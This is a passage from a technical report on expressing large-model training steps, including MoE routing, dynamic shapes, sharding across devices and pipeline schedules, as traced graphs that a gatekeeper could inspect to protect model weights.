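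Packed sequences are a second source of varying sizes. Training documents differ in length, so teams often pack several end to end into one long row, and the number of documents changes from row to row. Filtered batches are a third source. A team might train only on tokens with a loss above some threshold. PyTorch code for this usually calls `nonzero`, which returns the positions of the entries that pass the test. PyTorch's *Backed vs Unbacked Symints* (2025) lists `nonzero` as a typical source of unknown sizes.

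Document lengths are available before a step starts, so the outer loop can handle them in ordinary Python. Routing and any filter that uses the model's own outputs run during the step, so under a strict policy the graph has to handle them.

### Padding and buckets

Padding takes the least work. Suppose a batch holds three sequences of 3, 2 and 4 tokens. The loop fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens to make a 3 by 4 tensor, which has 12 places for 9 real tokens. The graph also needs a mask that marks the real tokens, and the loss has to divide by 9 instead of 12.

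Packing several documents into each fixed-length row wastes less space than padding each document separately. If a row holds 8,192 tokens, for example, only the end of the row needs padding. The training loop also passes in a second tensor that gives each token's document number, which the attention layers use to let tokens draw only on others from the same document. The row's shape never changes, because the document lengths are encoded in the values of the second tensor.

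A filter can also keep tensors at a fixed size if the graph gives unwanted tokens zero weight in the loss, although processing those tokens still takes time. The graph could instead keep the thousand highest-scoring tokens, but that is a slightly different training method from keeping every token above a threshold.

When sequence lengths vary widely, a team can prepare graphs for a few sizes, called buckets, and pad each batch to the next size up. With buckets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, a sequence of 2,100 tokens is padded to 4,096, so almost half of the result is padding. Adding more buckets reduces padding but gives the gatekeeper more graphs to inspect.

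PyTorch now lets programmers declare buckets explicitly. *ShapesSpec* (Sakka and Fu, 2026) shows how to compile four versions of one function: for a batch size of 1, a batch size of 3, any batch size over 100, and all other sizes. The programmer still has to write the code that picks a version, which suits an outer loop where the size is already known. If the size is computed inside the model, either the choice has to move into the graph with an operation like `lax.switch`, or a piecewise policy has to expose which of the four buckets applies to outside code, which reveals at most two bits.

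### A fixed capacity for each expert

The same idea works inside an MoE layer. The programmer gives every expert a fixed number of slots, its capacity, based on the load it would get if the router spread tokens evenly:

capacity = capacity factor × tokens × experts per token ÷ number of experts

If a router assigns each of 8,192 tokens to 8 of a layer's 64 experts, it makes 65,536 assignments, an average of 1,024 per expert. A capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 1,280 slots, or 81,920 across the layer, so at least 16,384 slots (20%) stay empty. If the router sends 1,500 tokens to one expert, the layer still drops 220 of them, because they can't use another expert's empty slots.

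| Capacity factor | Slots per expert | Slots in total | Minimum share empty | Dropped by an expert that draws 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 0% | 476 |
| 1.25 | 1,280 | 81,920 | 20% | 220 |
| 1.5 | 1,536 | 98,304 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 524,288 | 87.5% | 0 |

Only a capacity factor of 8 rules out dropping any tokens, since the router could send all 8,192 to the same expert. The common range is 1.0 to 1.25, according to *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration* in the manual for MaxText, a JAX codebase for training large models.

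Dropping a token here means that one expert contributes nothing to it. The token keeps the results from its other seven experts, unless those are full too. Which tokens are dropped depends on the rest of the batch, so the same text can produce slightly different results in different batches.

This graph is easy for a gatekeeper to inspect. The layer copies tokens into a tensor of 64 by 1,280 rows and performs 64 matrix multiplications of equal size, all with standard operations. But it either discards part of the computation the model specifies or processes a lot of padding.

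### Keeping every token

Dropless methods process every assignment. The crudest one runs each token through all 64 experts and masks out the 56 unneeded results, which takes eight times the necessary expert arithmetic. MaxText's *moe configuration* lists this option as a baseline.

A better method uses the fact that the total never changes. The router always makes 65,536 assignments for 8,192 tokens, and only their division among the experts varies. The program can therefore sort the assignments by expert, store them in a buffer of exactly 65,536 rows, and pass the 64 group sizes as data:

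```python
# expert_ids has 65,536 entries, eight in a row for each token
order = jnp.argsort(expert_ids)
rows = tokens[order // 8]
sizes = jnp.bincount(expert_ids, length=64)
result = jax.lax.ragged_dot(rows, expert_weights, sizes)
```

If the first two sizes are 900 and 1,500, `ragged_dot` multiplies rows 0 to 899 by the first expert's matrix and rows 900 to 2,399 by the second's. Engineers call this a ragged or grouped matrix multiplication. The program then puts the results back in their original order and takes a weighted sum of the eight results for each token. Every tensor has a fixed shape, without padding or dropped tokens.

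The operation's format does not determine how efficiently a chip runs it. In *Heads up*, a notice to XLA developers, Park (2024) said that the fallback version would pad the groups and perform an ordinary multiplication. JAX's *Experimental pallas-triton lowering of ragged_dot_general on GPU* describes the same problem in JAX's GPU version, which padded the input to the worst case and masked the excess. It adds an experimental kernel to replace that version. The TPU version was already good. A laboratory using GPUs will therefore probably want a specialized kernel.

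### The cost of a fixed buffer across GPUs

When the experts sit on different GPUs, the total number of assignments is still fixed, but the number each GPU receives depends on the routing. Suppose eight GPUs each hold 8 of the 64 experts and start with 8,192 tokens. If each token goes to eight experts, each GPU sends out 65,536 assignments. With even routing, it also receives 65,536, but if every token were routed to the eight experts on one GPU, that GPU would receive 524,288. At DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168 numbers per token, in a 16-bit format, the receiving buffer needs 0.9 GB for even routing and 7.5 GB for the worst case.

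PyTorch code can avoid the large buffer by copying the counts to the CPU and reserving exactly enough memory, but the GPU may sit idle in the meantime. `jax.jit` needs the buffer's shape during tracing, so a dropless JAX program normally reserves enough memory for the worst case. *Dropless MoE Training in JAX with Primus-Turbo* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this has the benefit that no step has to wait for the CPU to receive a size.

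The team, from the chip company AMD, measured both approaches by training the full DeepSeek-V3 in MaxText on 64 MI355X GPUs with 288 GB of memory each. JAX's own `ragged_dot` needed about 444 GiB and ran out of memory even with one sequence per GPU, so both dropless versions below use AMD's grouped-multiplication kernel. One exchanges tokens between GPUs with JAX's general operation, and the other uses DeepEP, a communication library built for MoE models. The speeds and losses are for seven sequences per GPU. C4 is a large set of web text.

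| Method | Tokens per second per GPU, synthetic data | Same, on C4 | Loss after 2,000 steps on C4 | Most sequences per GPU that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor 1.25 | 1,210 | 1,009 | 5.163 | 16 |
| Capacity factor 2 | 934 | 810 | 5.119 | 16 |
| Capacity factor 4 | 576 | 522 | 5.081 | 8 |
| Dropless, general exchange | 975 | 753 | 4.999 | 7 |
| Dropless, DeepEP | 1,122 | 818 | 5.003 | 9 |

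Dropless training with DeepEP was 7% slower than training with a capacity factor of 1.25 on synthetic data and 19% slower on real text. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to many tokens in real text being routed to a few popular experts, which makes the other GPUs wait. They didn't adjust the settings that encourage even routing, so a team could probably narrow the gap by tuning them.

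The loss was lower without dropping tokens, both at every step and after equal training time. This result is not decisive, because the runs covered only about 3.7 billion tokens, which is very early in training for a model of this size, and AMD was promoting its own library. The comparison also used the same batch size for both, although dropping tokens leaves room for a larger batch. On synthetic data, the 1.25 setting reached 1,438 tokens per second with 16 sequences per GPU, 21% more than the best dropless result.

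Older evidence supports the same conclusion, though. MegaBlocks, an early dropless system for PyTorch, trained 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as a padded system at equal quality, according to slides by Gale. Those tests used eight GPUs and sent each token to only one of 64 experts.

AMD's kernels are custom calls, so a gatekeeper would have to permit each one by name. The protected side would also have to set up DeepEP's communication before the graph runs. The kernels work for any MoE model that fits their interface, so a laboratory could review them once instead of for every experiment.

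### Smaller buffers with a fallback

A team can also choose a buffer between the two extremes. MaxText reserves space for the worst case by default, but the `ragged_buffer_factor` setting replaces that with a multiple of the even load. MaxText then drops any tokens that don't fit. This wastes less space than setting a capacity for each expert, because all the experts on a GPU share the buffer. In the earlier batch of 65,536 assignments, spread over eight GPUs, a factor of 1.25 gives each GPU 10,240 rows. If one expert receives 1,500 tokens, none are dropped as long as the other seven on its GPU receive no more than 8,740 in total.

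Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for large-scale training, neither drops nor pads tokens by default, according to NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*. An experimental alternative in NVIDIA's *MoE Paged Stash* sets a fixed budget and checks after each forward and backward pass whether any GPU exceeded it. If one did, the program reruns the whole step without the budget, so the run keeps every token. Reruns are rare if the budget is well chosen.

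The feature also reduces the memory that the backward pass needs. All the layers share one large working buffer. After each layer runs, the program copies the rows the layer used into pages of 64 tokens, and copies them back when the backward pass reaches that layer. In the eight-GPU example, a layer that received 70,000 rows would fill 1,094 pages, compared with 8,192 in the worst case, and with a hundred layers this difference determines whether the model fits in memory.

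Under a strict graph-only policy, the rerun would need a second approved graph, perhaps one that processes the batch in smaller pieces with worst-case buffers. A trusted service on the protected side could select which graph to run. Letting the outer loop select it would leak one bit of routing information to it per step.

To speed up training, NVIDIA's newer kernels read the group sizes from GPU memory, so a CUDA graph, which needs fixed shapes, can cover the full step. NVIDIA's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* reports gains of up to 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 93% for GPT-OSS in internal pretraining tests. These kernels also merge several operations and convert numbers to smaller formats, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of fixed buffers. NVIDIA's *MoE Training Optimization* still recommends leaving the expert computation out of the CUDA graph as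 the safer default for dropless models.

That caution doesn't directly apply to a graph-only policy, because an FX graph can contain a size that is unknown until the graph runs. A trusted program inside the enclave could run the graph, read the size from the GPU and reserve the right amount of memory. This would be somewhat slower, but it wouldn't require running any of the researcher's Python.

### Symbolic sizes in PyTorch

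Leaving a size as a symbol demands the most from the compiler, because every operation that touches the tensor has to work without knowing the number. PyTorch has two kinds of symbol, which differ in how they handle a function like this:

```python
def f(x):
    if x.shape[0] < 1024:
        return small_version(x)
    return general_version(x)
```

Suppose a researcher traces `f` with ten rows. If the tracer specializes, the graph is valid only for ten rows. If it uses a backed symbol, it records the size as `s0` and stores ten as a hint. It uses the hint to choose `small_version` and adds a guard that `s0` is below 1,024. The graph then works for any batch with fewer than 1,024 rows, but 2,000 rows would trigger another trace.

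An unbacked symbol, such as `u0`, has no value that the tracer may use to choose a branch. PyTorch introduced these symbols for numbers computed during the run, and researchers can now also use them for ordinary inputs. The tracer stops at the `if` above with a data-dependent error unless it can prove whether the condition is true or false.

PyTorch's *Troubleshooting GuardOnDataDependentSymNode Errors* (2025) recommends several fixes. If `general_version` gives correct results for every size, the researcher can wrap the condition in `guard_or_false`, which takes the general path when the tracer can't determine whether the condition is true. If the researcher knows the batch size will always be below 1024, they can write `torch._check(x.shape[0] < 1024)`. The tracer treats the condition as true, and the graph checks it at runtime. If the program needs both branches, the researcher can use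 `torch.cond` or padding.

The expression `self.mlps[x.item()]` uses a computed number to pick a sub-network from a Python list. PyTorch's documentation calls this pattern unfixable and suggests a graph break, which a strict policy forbids. If the sub-networks have the same structure, the researcher can instead stack their weights into one tensor and select from that, much as grouped multiplication does for experts.

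Small choices in how a program stores sizes can affect whether tracing works. For packed sequences of 3, 2 and 4 tokens, a program can store either the lengths or the offsets 0, 3, 5 and 9. PyTorch recommends storing lengths. If the tracer treats the offsets as unknown numbers, each sequence's size becomes a difference such as `u2 - u1`, which the tracer can't easily verify is a valid size.

Unbacked symbols suit a graph-only policy better because their graphs have no hidden limits. The guards on a backed graph depend on the example input and on which branches PyTorch's own code took, so a team can't be sure in advance which batches the graph covers. Sakka, Venkataraman and Ren (2026), in *Backed to Unbacked*, expect unbacked symbols to become dominant in frontier work for this reason. They wanted teams to be able to prepare a known set of graphs before a run, which a gatekeeper also needs.

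Speed was the main objection. In January 2026, Sakka and colleagues reported a drop of around 30% on models running in vLLM, a program for serving language models. Often the compiler had skipped an optimization because it didn't know a tensor's size, or had failed to prove something obvious. For instance, it couldn't prove that `u0 * 12` was larger than `u0`, an unknown size, because `u0` might be zero. The remedy was to let researchers supply a typical size as an optimization hint, which can affect the code's speed but not which sizes it accepts. By March, PyTorch's *Unbacked Dynamic Shapes Shouldn't Be Slower* reported equal speed on all the Hugging Face models in its benchmark and on more than 30 models in vLLM. These tests didn't include large distributed training runs.

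Tools for preparing graphs with data-dependent sizes have also improved. The interface Sakka and Fu describe brought unbacked inputs to `torch.export` and lets researchers declare that two sizes are equal or that one is a multiple of the other. Tracing many symbols can be slow, but PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* reports that developers cut the time for one export from 264 seconds to 87.

Symbolic sizes create a small security problem because a graph could return a tensor of zeros whose length encodes a weight. A limit on output values therefore has to cover shapes too. The simplest rule would require every output to have a shape fixed in advance, while letting sizes vary inside the graph. The protected side would also need a memory limit in case a computed size is enormous.

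### Tracing DeepSeek-V3 with symbolic sizes

In October 2025, *Slaying Framework Data-Dependent Errors Dragon* reported that PyTorch's developers had removed most of the data-dependent errors caused by PyTorch's own code. They had changed more than 270 branches in that code, and user reports of such errors had fallen from over 35 to 5. TorchTitan's DeepSeek-V3 trainer soon exposed more of these errors.

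GraphTrainer had to trace with the batch size and sequence length as unbacked symbols, which the 11 fixes mentioned earlier made possible. The developers also wanted to split each batch into chunks so that communication between experts could overlap with computation. If the batch has `u0` sequences, half of it has `u0 // 2`, rounded down. A graph can express the chunks only if `u0` stays symbolic throughout.

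According to PyTorch, every subsystem the trainer used had at least one place that assumed an ordinary integer. The table groups the fixes by the part of PyTorch they repaired.

| Part of PyTorch | Fixes | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication and standard attention | 2 | Converted symbolic sizes to fixed integers |
| Symbol tracking | 2 | Rejected some sizes derived from other symbols, and some symbols from an outer trace |
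| Communication | 2 | Confused its own symbols with those of the surrounding trace, and used one number for two purposes |
| Graph recording | 1 | Lost the link between a symbol and the tensor it came from |
| Inductor | 1 | Needed concrete numbers to compare memory layouts |
| Sharded tensors | 1 | Failed to recognise equivalent layouts |
| FlexAttention, a customisable attention operation | 1 | Couldn't handle conditions on symbolic sizes |
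| Diagnostic records | 1 | Had no way to report an expected size without fixing the real one |

The developers followed one rule throughout: "Semantics stay symbolic; hints are for policy only." Anything that affects the result, such as a tensor's size or where to split it, must remain a symbol. Hints may only help the compiler choose between correct ways of running the graph. The compiler stops with an error if it needs a hint for such a choice and the researcher hasn't given one.

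The second communication fix illustrates the rule. GPUs exchange data more efficiently in a few large messages than in many small ones, so the compiler merges small tensors before sending them. Suppose one tensor has `u0 // 2` rows, each containing 7,168 numbers of 16 bits, and the hint for `u0` is 8.

1. The compiler has to decide how many tensors to put in one message. It uses the hint, which gives 4 rows and 57,344 bytes.
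2. It then records the operations that build the message. Here it writes the size as `u0 // 2` times 7,168, and keeps the tensor's position in the message symbolic too.
3. If a later batch has 10 sequences, the graph sends 5 rows. The message is a little larger than the compiler planned, but it contains the right data.

Before the fix, the merging code didn't distinguish between these uses. A number needed only for the first step could end up in the second, which would make the graph valid for only one batch size.

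The fix for sharded tensors dealt with a comparison. PyTorch describes a tensor's memory layout with strides, the distance in memory from one row or column to the next. During the forward pass, it had saved the strides of one tensor as `(u1, 1)`. The gradient came back in the backward pass with strides `(Max(1, u3), 1)`. Both described a valid layout, but PyTorch tried to recalculate the full tensor's strides, reached a comparison between symbols and stopped. The new code works through three possibilities:

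1. If it can prove that the strides are equal, it reuses the saved layout.
2. If the new strides have the usual form for a tensor stored without gaps, as `Max(1, u3)` does, it accepts them.
3. Otherwise, it adds a check to the graph that the strides match, and continues tracing on the assumption that they do.

A gatekeeper would have to permit such checks, since a graph without them could read the wrong parts of memory if the assumption failed.

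With all 11 fixes, the full trainer traces with both kinds of attention. PyTorch runs an integration test of the chunked version on H100 GPUs but gives no speed or memory figures for it. The work concerns batch size and sequence length, so it doesn't show that the compiler can handle every way of routing tokens to experts.

Several gaps remain, besides the input that ordinary Dynamo still rejects. The shortcut for sharded tensors doesn't cover gradients that must change sharding. Code that branches on an unknown size still fails, as it should under the rule. PyTorch's developers also expect new training programs to reveal more operations that assume fixed sizes. Faults that silently fix a size are harder to catch than those that raise an error, because the graph still works correctly on the batch used to trace it. Before submitting a graph, a team should therefore run it on a proxy model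 with several batch sizes and sequence lengths, including odd numbers that don't divide evenly into chunks.

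## Partitioning one program across many machines

A frontier laboratory has little use for a graph that runs on only one accelerator, even if it handles every batch size, because a large model's weights don't fit in one accelerator's memory. Laboratories divide the weights and the training data among thousands of accelerators. Most training code does this in the SPMD style (single program, multiple data), in which every accelerator runs the same program on its own shard. This suits a graph-only policy, because the gatekeeper inspects only one program however many accelerators run it. But the accelerators have to exchange data many times per step, and either the researcher or a compiler has to add those exchanges to the program.

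### One matrix multiplication on four devices

Suppose x is an 8 by 4 tensor with one row per example, and W is a 4 by 16 weight matrix. Their product y is 8 by 16.

Four devices can divide this work by example. Each takes two rows of x and a full copy of W, and computes two complete rows of y without communication. In the backward pass, each device computes the gradient of W from only its own two examples, so the devices must sum their four gradients. They do this with an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums a tensor across devices and gives each device the total.

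The four devices can also split the inner dimension, each taking one column of x and the matching row of W. Each device then stores only a quarter of W, but it computes a partial sum for every entry of y. For example, if a row of x is 1, 2, 3, 4 and a column of W is 5, 6, 7, 8, the resulting entry of y should be 70, but the devices hold 5, 12, 21 and 32. They have to add these up before applying a sigmoid.

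| | Split by example | Split along the inner dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Each device stores | 2 rows of x, all of W | 1 column of x, 1 row of W |
| Each device computes | 2 finished rows of y | Partial sums for all of y |
| Forward communication | None | All-reduce or reduce-scatter |
| Backward communication | All-reduce of W's gradient | None, if every device has y's full gradient |

An all-reduce is necessary only if every device needs all of y. If each device needs just two rows, a reduce-scatter is enough, because it leaves each device with its own rows of the total. According to *GSPMD* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021), an efficient reduce-scatter needs half as much communication as an all-reduce.

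### How GSPMD fills in the communication

The researcher's mathematics is `x @ W` however the matrices are split across devices. GSPMD, the partitioner that Google built into its XLA compiler, therefore lets the researcher write the training step as if for one device and annotate a few tensors to show how to split them. GSPMD then works out how to split every other tensor and inserts the necessary communication between devices.

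Suppose the four devices form a 2 by 2 mesh with axes `a` and `b`. The researcher splits the rows of x along `a` and the columns of W along `b`. A second layer has a 16 by 4 weight matrix, W2, and the researcher splits its rows along `b`.

1. The rows of y come from the rows of x, and its columns from the columns of W. GSPMD therefore splits y both ways, and each device computes a 4 by 8 block without communication.
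2. The sigmoid acts on each entry separately, so its output keeps the same sharding.
3. Multiplying by W2 sums over a dimension that is split along `b`. Each pair of devices on that axis holds partial sums, so GSPMD inserts an all-reduce within each pair.

The backward pass needs no extra annotations, because the gradient of an annotated tensor gets the same annotation.

GSPMD makes several passes over a real graph, alternating between going from inputs to outputs and from outputs to inputs. It can only make the shardings it has inferred finer, so the process must eventually stop. By default, it never changes the researcher's annotations.

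Two neighbouring operations may imply incompatible shardings for the same tensor. GSPMD handles these conflicts by giving each type of operation a priority. Elementwise operations such as the sigmoid come first, since they need no communication when their inputs and outputs are sharded the same way, and matrix multiplications come later. If the researcher's annotations conflict, GSPMD still produces a correct program by adding steps that move data between devices. For example, if one operation leaves a tensor split by rows and the next needs it split by columns, GSPMD inserts an all-to-all, in which every device sends a piece to every other device. The researcher sees no error message, but the program may be much slower than expected.

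Choosing good annotations can take several attempts. Xu and colleagues describe three layouts for a large transformer. The first split the activations across only some of the devices, so they used too much memory, and the second only partly solved this. The final layout split every long-lived tensor across all the devices. It needed seven annotations per layer, covering about 0.7% of the tensors in the graph. The team reports using 50 to 62% of the hardware's computing capacity on up to 2,048 TPU cores, across test models with up to a trillion parameters.

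This division of labour is convenient for a gatekeeper. A submitted graph can contain only the mathematics and the annotations, while a trusted copy of the partitioner adds the communication on the protected side. A researcher can try another layout by changing only the annotations, so a laboratory could probably approve such changes automatically.

### Shardy, explicit sharding and shard_map

GSPMD's automatic choices can be hard to predict or override. Its successor, Shardy, combines GSPMD's method of propagating annotations with ideas from PartIR, another Google partitioner. *Shardy* (Chrzaszcz and Jiang, 2024) lists some limitations of GSPMD, including its hard-coded rules for each operation and its lack of a built-in concept of a mesh or named axes.

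Shardy lets researchers set the order in which their annotations take effect. They might first split the batch, then the matrix operations, and finally the stored optimizer state. *Propagation*, from the documentation of the open-source OpenXLA project, explains that these user priorities outrank the priorities for types of operation. Within both sets of priorities, Shardy can resolve remaining conflicts aggressively, which may save memory but require more communication. *PartIR* (2024) notes that Shardy still relied on GSPMD's code to insert the communication, and OpenXLA planned to replace that code.

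JAX has used Shardy by default since July 2025, according to JAX's *Change log*, and planned to make it the only partitioner from March 2026. JAX's migration guide warns that a program may slow down or run out of memory after the switch, because Shardy sometimes resolves conflicts differently. The usual remedy is to add annotations. Google reports equal or better performance on the many programs it has moved. A laboratory should still rerun its approved graphs with the new partitioner before upgrading its weight enclave, because a graph that barely fitted in memory might no longer fit.

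Explicit sharding gives the programmer more control by making the sharding part of a tensor's type. JAX prints `float32[8,4@d]` as the type of an 8 by 4 tensor whose columns are split along axis `d`. The code below divides the earlier multiplication along its inner dimension.

```python
jax.set_mesh(jax.make_mesh((4,), ("d",)))
x = jax.device_put(x, jax.P(None, "d"))    # split the columns of x
W = jax.device_put(W, jax.P("d", None))    # split the rows of W

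y = jnp.dot(x, W)                                    # error
y = jnp.dot(x, W, out_sharding=jax.P(None, None))    # all-reduce
y = jnp.dot(x, W, out_sharding=jax.P("d", None))     # reduce-scatter
```

The first multiplication fails because JAX can't determine which result the programmer wants. In automatic mode, the compiler would have chosen one silently. JAX's *Distributed arrays and automatic parallelization* describes the aim as making programmers face the important decisions about parallelism. JAX still inserts communication when it treats the result as obvious, and a programmer can switch any function back to automatic mode. Meshes now use explicit mode by default.

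JAX can also leave the four partial sums unreduced and add them later, which is useful for gradients. ezyang (2026) says the types that track these pending sums are poorly documented. But errors like the one above appear during tracing, and JAX can treat one ordinary computer as eight devices, so a researcher can catch these errors before submitting a job.

`shard_map` hands over the communication as well. The function receives one device's pieces, and the programmer writes each collective:

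```python
@jax.shard_map(out_specs=jax.P("d", None))
def matmul(x_part, W_part):
    partial = jnp.dot(x_part, W_part)
    return jax.lax.psum_scatter(partial, "d", tiled=True)
```

The last line is the reduce-scatter. Since March 2026, `shard_map` in explicit mode has raised an error if an input's sharding differs from the one the programmer declared. Before then, it moved the data without warning.

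A graph made with `shard_map` contains collectives that the researcher chose, so the gatekeeper has to permit them. They shouldn't leak weights as long as only protected devices take part, but a badly written collective could make the whole job hang.

### DTensor, SimpleFSDP and AutoParallel

PyTorch programmers have traditionally written the communication between machines by hand. ezyang wrote in August 2025 that JAX was "years ahead in compile-driven parallelism techniques" and that PyTorch had only recently begun adding automatic alternatives.

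DTensor is PyTorch's counterpart to a sharded JAX array. It records whether each mesh axis holds copies of a tensor, slices of it or partial sums. When eager code multiplies two DTensors, PyTorch looks up a rule for that operation, inserts any communication it needs, and returns another DTensor.

Eager code runs one operation at a time, so DTensor chooses shardings greedily. For each operation, it picks the sharding that needs the least communication, even if the next operation then needs more. GSPMD can avoid some of these mistakes because it has the whole graph and also works backwards from later operations.

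SimpleFSDP addresses the narrower problem of making FSDP (fully sharded data parallelism) traceable. FSDP splits the batch between devices, like the first method in the example, but each device stores only a slice of every weight matrix. The devices gather the full matrix just before a layer uses it. PyTorch's usual eager version fetches the next layer's weights early, and `torch.compile` has trouble tracing that early fetch, so it compiles only the arithmetic. *SimpleFSDP* (2024) describes a version that uses only features `torch.compile` can trace. The arithmetic and the communication are then in one graph, where the compiler can merge small messages and start them earlier. GraphTrainer, the experimental whole-step tracer described earlier, uses SimpleFSDP.

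AutoParallel has a much larger goal, similar to GSPMD's. It is meant to take a program written for one device and find a good sharding automatically, ideally rediscovering the standard methods. It was unfinished in August 2025, and TorchTitan has since moved towards having programmers write more of the communication themselves.

### SPMD types

One reason for that move is that hand-written communication can produce wrong gradients without raising an error. Suppose all four devices have the same x, and each multiplies it by four of W's 16 columns. In the backward pass, each device computes only its own columns' contribution to the gradient of x, so the devices have to add the four results together. PyTorch normally derives the backward pass automatically, but its ordinary collectives don't support this. In their April 2026 keynote, PyTorch's developers explained that frameworks like Megatron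 rely on special functions that do nothing in the forward pass and perform an all-reduce in the backward pass. If a programmer leaves one out, training continues with the wrong gradients.

The PyTorch library SPMD types, which adapts ideas from JAX's explicit sharding, catches this mistake. The programmer labels tensors on each mesh axis, and the label also determines what the gradient should look like.

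| Label | Value in the forward pass | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Same on every device | Partial sums |
| Partial | Partial sums | Same on every device |
| Invariant | Same on every device | Same on every device |
| Varying | May differ | May differ |

In the example above, x must be Replicate because each device produces only part of x's gradient. If the programmer labels x Invariant and combines it with a Varying tensor, the checker stops with an error and suggests a conversion that adds the missing all-reduce to the backward pass.

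The library never inserts communication, so the programmer writes every collective. The checker verifies that each collective's input and output have the right labels. It can check a program for many GPUs on a single device. A team can then turn the checker off for the real run, which uses plain tensors.

TorchTitan now uses SPMD types by default. *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (Pawakapan, 2026) compares training throughput under this default with throughput under the previous one, which used DTensor for some of the computation. The tests ran on eight H100 GPUs, with sequences of 2,048 tokens and small debugging versions of three models.

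| Model | Eager | Eager with CUDA graphs | Compiled with Inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | +44% | +1% | +9% |
| Qwen3 (mixture of experts) | +42% | −1% | +5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | +46% | +7% | +5% |

For Llama 3, eager throughput rose from about 48,500 to 69,800 tokens per second. The CUDA-graph results for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 are too noisy to show a difference.

The eager gains probably overstate the benefit for a real model. Peak memory was below 1 GiB in every run, so the GPUs had little arithmetic to do and DTensor's fixed overhead per operation took up a large share of the time. The gains also matter less under a graph-only policy, because tracing a DTensor program records the underlying operations and removes that overhead. The compiled versions above still improved because TorchTitan compiles only parts of the training step. A laboratory that traces the whole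 step into one graph would benefit mainly from the checks on gradients.

### Which gaps have closed

The SPMD types and other recent work address several of the weaknesses that ezyang listed in August 2025.

| Weakness in August 2025 | Position a year later |
|---|---|
| DTensor chooses shardings greedily | Not fixed in DTensor, but TorchTitan's programmers now choose the communication |
| Some operations have no DTensor rule and fail | PyTorch has more than doubled its coverage |
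| Collectives have no automatic gradients | SPMD types provide matching backward operations |
| DTensor adds a large overhead to eager code | TorchTitan is removing it from the forward and backward passes |
| DTensor can't describe experts with unequal loads | Still true, with a partial workaround |

PyTorch has also added an option that makes DTensor raise an error instead of silently moving data. The error shows programmers where a greedy choice has added communication, though DTensor still can't plan ahead.

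The remaining gap in expert parallelism arises because DTensor describes a split tensor as a regular division of a larger one, which uneven routing doesn't produce. TorchTitan therefore runs the experts in a local region, where the code works with each device's own tensor. With DTensor, PyTorch doesn't track the sharding inside that region, so the programmer has to specify it again when a tensor leaves it. SPMD types still track which values differ between devices and which need to be summed, but not how the pieces fit into the whole tensor.

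A team can still trace a mixture-of-experts model, since GraphTrainer can already trace DeepSeek-V3 with its experts spread across GPUs. But the programmer has to write that part of the communication because a compiler can't yet work it out from a few annotations.

### Frontier models trained in JAX

The strongest evidence that traced programs can express frontier training comes from Google, which trains its Gemini models in JAX. The first Gemini report, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models*, describes training across TPU clusters in several data centres. Each cluster split the model among its chips, and different clusters worked on different data. A single Python process directed the run through Pathways, Google's system for coordinating large numbers of accelerators. The report also states that GSPMD partitioned the training step, so at least that model's step was compiled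 as a traced program.

Later documents are briefer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) says only that "Training was done using JAX and ML Pathways", and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* repeat the sentence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card. Google has since released several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

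The model cards' statement about software doesn't specify what Google compiles. Using JAX doesn't prove that the whole step was one graph, because JAX sends even its eager operations through XLA individually. But directing thousands of chips one operation at a time would be very slow, so Google almost certainly traces large parts of the step. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* says that Pathways coordinates training on tens of thousands of chips.

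One Python process controls the compiled programs that do the computation, which resembles the outer loop and graph that a graph-only policy needs. But an ordinary JAX process can also copy any array back and print it. Google's documents therefore support the claim that a frontier training step can be a traced program, but they don't show that Google's researchers could work without access to the arrays' values.

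Less is publicly known about how laboratories that use PyTorch divide their code. ezyang doesn't say which laboratories train with hand-optimized eager frameworks such as Megatron. DeepSeek has published some of its hand-written communication code, including the DeepEP library in AMD's tests, but hasn't shown that its full training step could be traced. By contrast, the unnamed frontier team mentioned earlier keeps `torch.compile` on all the time. So frontier training in PyTorch doesn't seem to require either style.

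Disclosures about finished models also leave out failed experiments. They don't show how much research code couldn't be traced, how often researchers ran small experiments eagerly, or how much time researchers spent rewriting ideas to suit the compiler. The disclosures also omit the number of custom kernels and Python callbacks that a gatekeeper would have to review or reject.

Google Open Source describes a team that trained a 32-billion-parameter language model in JAX on TPUs and saw persistent loss spikes after about 70,000 steps. The team tried gradient clipping, limiting the size of updates, skipping bad steps, rebuilding the optimizer's state and switching optimizers. None of these worked, so it changed the model's architecture and continued from the existing weights. JAX could express all of these changes, but under a graph-only policy nearly every attempt would have meant submitting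 a new graph while the run was unstable.

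## Expressing pipeline schedules and hand-tuned overlap

The SPMD style works well when every machine does the same work on different data. Many of the largest training runs also use pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine different layers of the model. Xhebraj, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Deep Learning Training with MPMD Pipeline Parallelism*, point out that neighbouring machines then need only pass activations and gradients to each other, which suits slow links. But one machine may be running a forward pass while another runs a backward pass through different layers, which is hard to express in a single program.

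### Four stages and eight microbatches

Suppose four machines each hold a quarter of the model's layers, called a stage. If the whole batch went through at once, three machines would be idle at any given time. The program therefore splits the batch into eight microbatches and sends them through one after another. In the forward passes below, each number is a microbatch and each dash is an idle slot.

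| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Machine 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – |
| Machine 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – |
| Machine 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

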